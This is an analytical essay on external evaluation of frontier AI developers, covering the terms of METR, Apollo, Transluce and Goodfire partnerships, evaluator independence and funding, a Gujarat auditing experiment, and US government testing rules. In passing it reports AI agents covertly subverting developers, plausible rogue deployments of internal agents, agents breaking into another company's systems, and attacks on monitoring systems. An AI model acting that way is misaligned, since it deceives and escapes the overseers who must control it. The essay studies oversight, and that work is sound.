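OpenAI's description of its standard practice also doesn't match the terms of an exercise that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose that it had done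 so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### The terms side by side

The table gives the main terms of six partnerships. A dash means that no term is known.

| Partnership | People and length | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no known end date | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR needs no approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them in public |
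| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Less than METR has | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed models, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain their effect |
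| METR at OpenAI | — | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | About six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, and researchers who can explain them | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
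| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

METR evaluates Anthropic's risks and conduct as a whole, but at OpenAI it evaluates a single training run.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, which Reuters described on 15 October. At the lowest tier, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio works on these terms. Evaluators at the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator at this tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic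 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR's six staff have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This may be more useful than the laptops, because employees can point the evaluators to problems they didn't know to ask about.

Anthropic addressed its fear of leaks by separating METR's researchers. Clubic reports that those who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic still withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR can therefore work with both companies, which the ban discussed in October would have prevented.

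The lowest tier is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control. Anthropic defends it by arguing that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to establish a working relationship. This reasoning resembles Huxham and Vangen's trust-building loop.

METR's history with Anthropic gives the argument some support. METR lists a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and further reviews in March and May 2026. In March it also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. So METR had done at least four smaller projects before it got employee-like access. But METR had also worked with OpenAI. It reviewed test methods there in 2025, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and took part in the summer monitoring exercise. A good working history therefore cannot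 be the whole reason Anthropic gave METR more access.

SecureBio's progress will be a better test of the tiers. It had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the current review. The approval rule will look like a probation period if SecureBio criticizes the chapter and then moves up a tier, but it is a veto if SecureBio still needs approval after several reviews.

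Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their work.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, and thezvi quotes the terms at length. Each evaluator has a separate subject. Together they cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, stages that testing shortly before a public release can miss.

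Apollo Research will assess whether models engage in subversion, meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. It has four claims to check:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

For this work Apollo can examine code, datasets and the results of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. It can also query checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the material is unfavourable.

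METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It is supposed to find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A single run is still a useful sample, but METR can't generalize from it to models that OpenAI trained differently.

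Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training and judge whether they are good enough and broad enough. In the follow-on assessment planned for early 2027, it would also learn how the results influence release decisions, since a company can run good tests and still ignore the results.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The project may well be the most useful of the four for fixing faults, but it offers the public the least independent check on OpenAI.

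### What Apollo can publish from conversations with staff

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo needs to know whether this happened, because it is assessing whether models attempted subversion during internal use. There are then three possible outcomes:

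1. OpenAI attests that the monitor was off. Apollo can publish this and take the missing week into account.
2. OpenAI does not attest, but Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records. It can publish the finding, although OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential details.
3. OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no other evidence. Apollo cannot repeat what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and that its conclusion about internal use is therefore weaker.

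The rule is defensible because employees can be wrong, and an evaluator shouldn't publish a serious claim based on one conversation. The right to report a refusal is also valuable because it lets readers know that Apollo asked about something that mattered to its conclusions.

Readers still won't know why OpenAI refused. The engineer may have been mistaken, the lawyers may have been cautious, or the claim may have been true and embarrassing. Readers would also learn far more if Apollo could say "OpenAI declined to attest that its monitors ran throughout the period" than if it could say only "OpenAI declined one attestation".

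The rules on whom Apollo can talk to are more restrictive. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI must be told before the evaluators have a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. An engineer who wants to raise a concern about a manager therefore cannot do so privately. OpenAI points out that the evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, but such a request would identify someone who wants to stay anonymous.

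### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees had a recent reason to be careful about contact with evaluators. OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang by 1 October, while it was still negotiating with outside assessors. Korbak worked on safety, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The alleged violations included work involving an external evaluator.

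Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing.

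Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes an open letter in which the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

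Both men doubt that the stated reason was the real one. Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but did not say what it was. They also said OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and OpenAI announced those contracts five weeks later.

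The Free Press Journal, summarising the Wall Street Journal, notes that the reports identify neither the information nor the organization that received it. The Journal did not say that the dismissals were connected to the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI has not said whether it told the three about the further breach. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable confidentiality rule or used one as a pretext.

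Either way, the dismissals could discourage staff from helping evaluators. CNBC quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is one dismissed employee's account, but if staff don't know which disclosures could get them fired, most will say as little as possible. Apollo's approved list may reassure the people on it but give everyone else a clear reason to stay away.

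### Do the pilots meet Altman's pledge?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' access was very narrow in scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Of the quoted terms, only those for Apollo and Transluce mention researchers who can provide context, which fits her count. She also objected that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff often discuss a problem there before anyone writes a formal report, so an evaluator without Slack access may see only the report.

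thezvi is glad that the agreements exist but argues that they do not meet the pledge. They are short pilots, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat. In the week he left, Balesni had seen auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

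Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) mainly criticizes OpenAI's control over the evaluators. OpenAI has the final say on much of what they investigate and in many cases can approve each member of their teams. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article with some care. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes similar limits on staff contact and notes that redacted evidence could make it hard for others to check Apollo's conclusions.

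OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying that the evaluators can see what matters most. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurances work, says they have deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible as part of that access. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded work.

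This defence has some merit. Some of the training data and records that Apollo can see belong to AL3, the highest level on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Few outside evaluators have had similar access. The terms have also improved since the summer. METR and Redwood had three weeks and could not disclose OpenAI's redactions, whereas Apollo has four months and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

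The narrow scope is partly Apollo Research's idea. Apollo published two relevant posts in the fortnight before the agreements. The first, on 3 November, proposes embedded evaluations built around specific claims and public reports, which is roughly how Apollo's pilot works. A team of six can probably reach firmer conclusions about four claims than about a whole company. But the second post, on 8 November, says that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify such claims, and a four-month pilot is not persistent. Apollo calls the pilot a first step towards broader access and disclosure.

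OpenAI emphasises depth, meaning how much an evaluator can see of a chosen subject, while its critics emphasise breadth, meaning whether the evaluator can choose the subject and talk to anyone who knows about it. An employee-like evaluator would need a good deal of both. OpenAI's terms provide some depth but very little breadth, so they do not meet the pledge as most people would understand it.

OpenAI's explanation that no standards exist is true, but Anthropic gave METR broad access within five weeks despite the same lack of standards and the same risk of leaks. OpenAI may have had additional worries after its summer incidents and the alleged breach of trust. These could justify a slower start, but OpenAI would still have to widen the terms to keep Altman's promise.

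### Reports published since the agreements

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the embedded team's work became public. The 20 October review covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the 5 November review covers risks from automated research and development. METR's publication list does not connect either review to the new access. The reviews are weak evidence of what the embedded team can achieve, because METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic risk reports without employee-like access and the October review appeared only five days after the announcement.

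METR also published a summary of the OpenAI monitoring exercise on 22 October, but the exercise took place in July and August under the older, more restrictive terms. As of 23 November, METR's list contained nothing from the new assessment of OpenAI's training run.

This means little, because neither Transluce nor Apollo was late in early December. If both had started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end on 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Apollo has not given a start date.

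## Evaluators who depend on the companies they assess

The developer chooses the evaluator, gives it access to the model and can end the arrangement. Whatever terms the evaluator signs, the developer also usually decides whether to invite it back, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report may lose its next project.

Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at 100 and expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a mild report and 70 per cent after a harsh one (these numbers are invented). Publishing the harsh report lowers the expected value of its access by 20, so it will publish only if its reputation or its sense of duty is worth more than that. The developer doesn't have to make a threat, because the evaluator can guess how it would react. Readers will also struggle to spot a softened report, since an evaluator can choose a safer question or leave out a claim without writing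 anything false. Working for several developers helps less than it might, because each of them can read what the evaluator published about the others.

Evaluators also accept conditions that fall short of their own standards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. OpenAI agreed to five business days, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio could have refused, but the model would then have had one less outside check. It published the timings in its AEF-1 disclosure, so readers can at least take them into account.

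### METR's pilot with four developers

The best evidence that dependence changes an evaluator's work comes from an evaluator. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR had no template to follow, and its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped to negotiate the agreements. The pilot had five steps:

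1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could redact details or make them anonymous. Until it had approved any of this material, it could leave the pilot silently, for any reason.
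4. METR wrote a public report on the industry, which the companies had no right to approve.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

METR calls the companies' lack of approval rights a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for review. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's dependence on the companies therefore did not stop it from publishing a serious and unflattering finding.

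METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to let them exit silently. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing its private report, readers would not know. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers punish a seller who stays silent because they know he has something to disclose. After a silent exit, readers don't know there is a report to disclose, so a company with bad results could withdraw without arousing suspicion.

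The same concern influenced METR's judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several details that supported its main claims were removed from the report without any note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

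A careful evaluator would cut many weak claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. The lack of comparisons is probably a greater loss, because developers have more reason to improve their safeguards if customers and officials can see which company has the worst ones. METR has been unusually open about these compromises, and other evaluators may make similar ones without mentioning them.

Developers still have a say in some of METR's other work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. METR tentatively plans to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Keeping the same participants without the silent exit would be good evidence that its bargaining position has improved.

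### Who pays the evaluators

METR did not charge for the Opus 5.5 evaluation. It accepts no compensation for assessing risks and relies on donations instead. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $17 million from a philanthropic funding initiative. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR states on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction.

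These rules and METR's philanthropic funding mean that a developer can't cut its budget. But METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and they let it use their products without paying for all the computing power. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Some ties between evaluators and developers are personal. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with developers' employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* notes that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR can be independent when it has links to people who work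 for Anthropic or invest in it. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. That answers the charge that developers fund it, but it doesn't exclude money from outside investors in those developers, so it only partly answers the critics.

If evaluators could have no personal ties to the companies they assess, few people could do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded a British consultancy that assesses complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

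The prospect of a job at an AI company may affect evaluators' independence as much as having worked at one. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares AI companies' hiring of outside experts to the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical US professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Hashim is writing mainly about academics, but evaluators' staff may also be tempted by jobs at the companies they assess, and rules about donations don't address this.

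By contrast, Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Each sum is about 14 times METR's new commitments.

Besides the fee, Faculty is tied to Anthropic through Accenture, its parent company. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its Claude models, including training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty published a finding that made businesses wary of Claude, it could damage a market in which Accenture has invested heavily. NPR found that neither company's press release on the evaluation work mentioned this potential conflict.

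There are some protections. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract, which a small firm might not be. However, working for several developers would not reduce Accenture's interest in selling services built on Claude, and forming similar business groups with those developers would add new conflicts of interest.

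A developer could also buy an evaluator. The buyer would then control the evaluator's budget, staff and publications, and rival developers would have good reason to stop sharing models with it, so one purchase could remove an evaluator from several partnerships. The risk is probably highest for firms whose tools developers want for themselves. Among OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, Goodfire seems to fit best, because under the terms thezvi quotes, its researchers use Goodfire's own platform to analyse OpenAI's models. Even without a sale, a founder who hopes for an offer has a reason not to offend a likely buyer.

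### The open letter and the case for paid assessors

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers signed the public letter on embedded evaluators. The letter, as quoted in The Straits Times, included three minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: AI developers should not own or govern it, it should not have "other significant commercial business" with them, and it should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

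These conditions allow developers to pay evaluators. Anthropic's fee to Faculty would be acceptable as long as it didn't depend on what Faculty found, but the joint business group appears to break the condition on commercial ties. METR seems to meet all three conditions, at least formally. The condition on rewards is hard to apply, because a developer can reward favorable findings by renewing only friendly evaluators, even if no contract mentions it. Free computing power and early access to models can also act as rewards. A contract that runs for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator reports, would partly solve this problem.

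Paid assessors could still be an improvement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donors choose causes for their own reasons and may lose interest. Fortune (2026) presents the argument for a market, which is that developers now have most of the expertise in AI safety, and regular work would draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into independent verification. Verification could then become a trusted sign of credibility, as financial audits did.

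METR's experience gives this argument some support. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. One well-funded nonprofit evidently can't build a profession by itself. But METR's difficulty hiring also suggests that more money from any source won't produce qualified evaluators quickly.

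The comparison with financial audit also has a weakness, because companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They cited a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

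### What happened to pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they hired and paid themselves. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

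The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
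- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules. At those plants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

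Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks put the figure at 59 per cent. The auditors had cheated by often reporting numbers just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without attracting attention.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
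| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The gap between what auditors reported and what re-checks found narrowed a great deal but did not close. The improvement also held among audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, as 15 of the 34 did in the second year. The same firm reported more truthfully at one plant than at another, depending on who had chosen it and whether anyone might check its work. This is a good reason to consider the terms of an AI evaluator's contract as well as its integrity.

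About six months after the last audits, emissions from plants under the new rules were also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10 per cent of plants at least once.

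The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Higher pay without re-checks would still allow bribes. Re-checks would do little if plants could still pick their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients. And an assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

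### Which parts could work for AI

Nothing in the public record suggests that AI evaluators invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. METR admitted to cautious wording and tolerating redactions, which are much milder faults. But AI developers can choose and drop their evaluators, just as Gujarat's plants could choose and drop their auditors under the old rules.

Central payment would be the easiest part to adopt. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund could pay evaluators at a fixed rate. Anthropic says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". A common fund would remove Accenture's direct fee, but not its joint business with Anthropic. It would do little to reduce METR's dependence on developers, because METR takes no fee and relies on them for access.

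For METR, assignment would matter more. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. That is close to the number of audit firms in the Gujarat study, but AI evaluators are more specialized. A random draw for a test of biological risks might have only SecureBio and one or two others to choose from, and some of those might have a conflict of interest.

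The lottery may not be essential. The auditors' incentives changed because a plant could no longer pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A separate body could choose the most suitable AI evaluator for each job and let the developer object only on listed grounds, such as a tie to a rival. If the earlier incentive model is right, few developers would accept this unless a law required it, because it would raise the chance of a damaging finding.

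The Gujarat experiment also attracted more auditors than it needed, partly because it paid well. An AI fund would have to compete with developers for staff, and it could assign an evaluator only if one had people free. At first, it would probably have to assign evaluators only to the most dangerous models.

Re-checking AI evaluations would be even harder. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, describes a field still looking for good metrics. Testing several agents on a single benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the tools evaluators use to review agents' behaviour need evaluation too. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, which would catch careless or invented results. It would be harder for that team to determine whether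 the first had asked the right questions or described a worrying result too gently.

Linking pay to accuracy could do harm because, without a known correct result to compare against, the fund would pay evaluators to agree with each other, and one that found a new danger would look inaccurate. Excluding evaluators from the fund for proven dishonesty would be safer. If a false report is worth 10 to an evaluator and a re-check has a one-in-five chance of exposing it, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. Losing several years of assigned work might be enough.

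Even honest reports might not lead to safer models. Gujarat's plants cut their emissions because a regulator could read the audits and shut the plants down. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

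## Government institutes: mandate, money and rivalry between states

A government institute could play the part in AI that the pollution regulator played in Gujarat, but it can stall too. The US centre has little money and no permanent director, and other agencies now make the main decisions about dangerous models. Britain's institute is better funded, but in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it.

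### Two directors gone in four months

The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lasted only days, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in April and left in July. Arvind Raman then became acting director while remaining head of NIST.

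The reported reason for removing Burns could make the job hard to fill. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do learned at a developer. A director who has worked for one company has a conflict of interest when judging that company or its rivals. The usual remedy is to keep the director out of cases involving the former employer. That would be awkward at a centre with only five developers to test, but the director could still handle the other four.

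### A tenth of a billion would be a large increase

The American centre gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. If one technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), the American budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing power. Over six months of 2026, donors committed about $71 million to METR, which may spend it over several years.

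Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Testers used to check whether an agent had booked the right flight. Now they have to read every step it took, because it can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company stands to benefit, because an overstretched tester can hold up a release, and a government review does more for a company's reputation if people respect the reviewer.

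The United States has the larger economy and most of the developers but spends less, the reverse of what Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances predicts. Part of the explanation is probably that the $10 million excludes testing done by US intelligence agencies, whose budgets are mostly secret. Britain also has its own reasons to spend more. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a trip to the United Nations to promote the institute as a leader in AI regulation and safety.

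### Closer to the White House

In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The centre's agreements with developers may never have required public reports, in which case stopping did not breach them, but outsiders have lost their main way of judging its work.

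Two months later, the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices. CNA, citing The Information, reported that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally, so the formal reporting line is unclear.

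Critics of the move worry that political appointees could alter or play down findings, including those on cyberattacks and biological weapons, to please the technology industry. Supporters think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

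The centre had less independence to lose than the critics imply. It already answered to Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, and the White House had been able to remove its director in April. The missing reports don't settle the matter, because they had stopped by August, before the planned move but after Kratsios and Cairncross had become involved.

The defenders' case is also unproven. Findings may reach decision-makers faster, but a small centre will struggle if its most senior people are working elsewhere. A larger budget or a return to publishing would be good evidence that the defenders are right. A finding that delayed a release the White House wanted would be stronger evidence.

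### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The centre's place in government also depends on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order's text appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

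1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified way to measure a model's advanced cyber abilities. The War Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA.
2. **Threshold.** The NSA's director determines when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the War Department.
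3. **Enquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. **Access.** If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Confidentiality and security rules protect the developer's property.
5. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

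Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or permit, so a developer can release a model regardless of what the government finds.

The order sets an access period of up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come some time before the public gets the model. CBS News describes the period simply as up to 30 days before release. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside testing.

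The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security issue overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

The Commerce Department has a minor role. The three lead departments must consult it, through NIST, when they design the process, but it is not among the bodies the NSA's director consults about the threshold. The order gives the most important decision to an intelligence agency. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* places the US testing centre at the heart of the federal review of advanced models, which may be true of the day-to-day work. But a developer can have a testing agreement with the centre and still need to deal separately with the officials who decide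 whether its model is covered.

### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order gives the director slightly less power than this suggests, since three departments build the benchmark. But it names only the director to decide which models qualify, and developers can't check the decision against a published standard.

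The NSA has an interest in seeing powerful hacking tools early, so it might set the threshold low and review models that pose little danger. It might also rely on a benchmark that misses a new kind of attack, and so fail to examine a model that can carry it out. A second team with access to the classified tests could catch both mistakes.

The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could be that second team. They already have secure facilities, relevant expertise and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

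This would give the NSA a competent critic, though not a fully independent one. Unlike METR, the research centres would not depend on developers. But they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and whose judgement they would be checking. It would help if another department, such as Homeland Security, chose the team and received its report directly.

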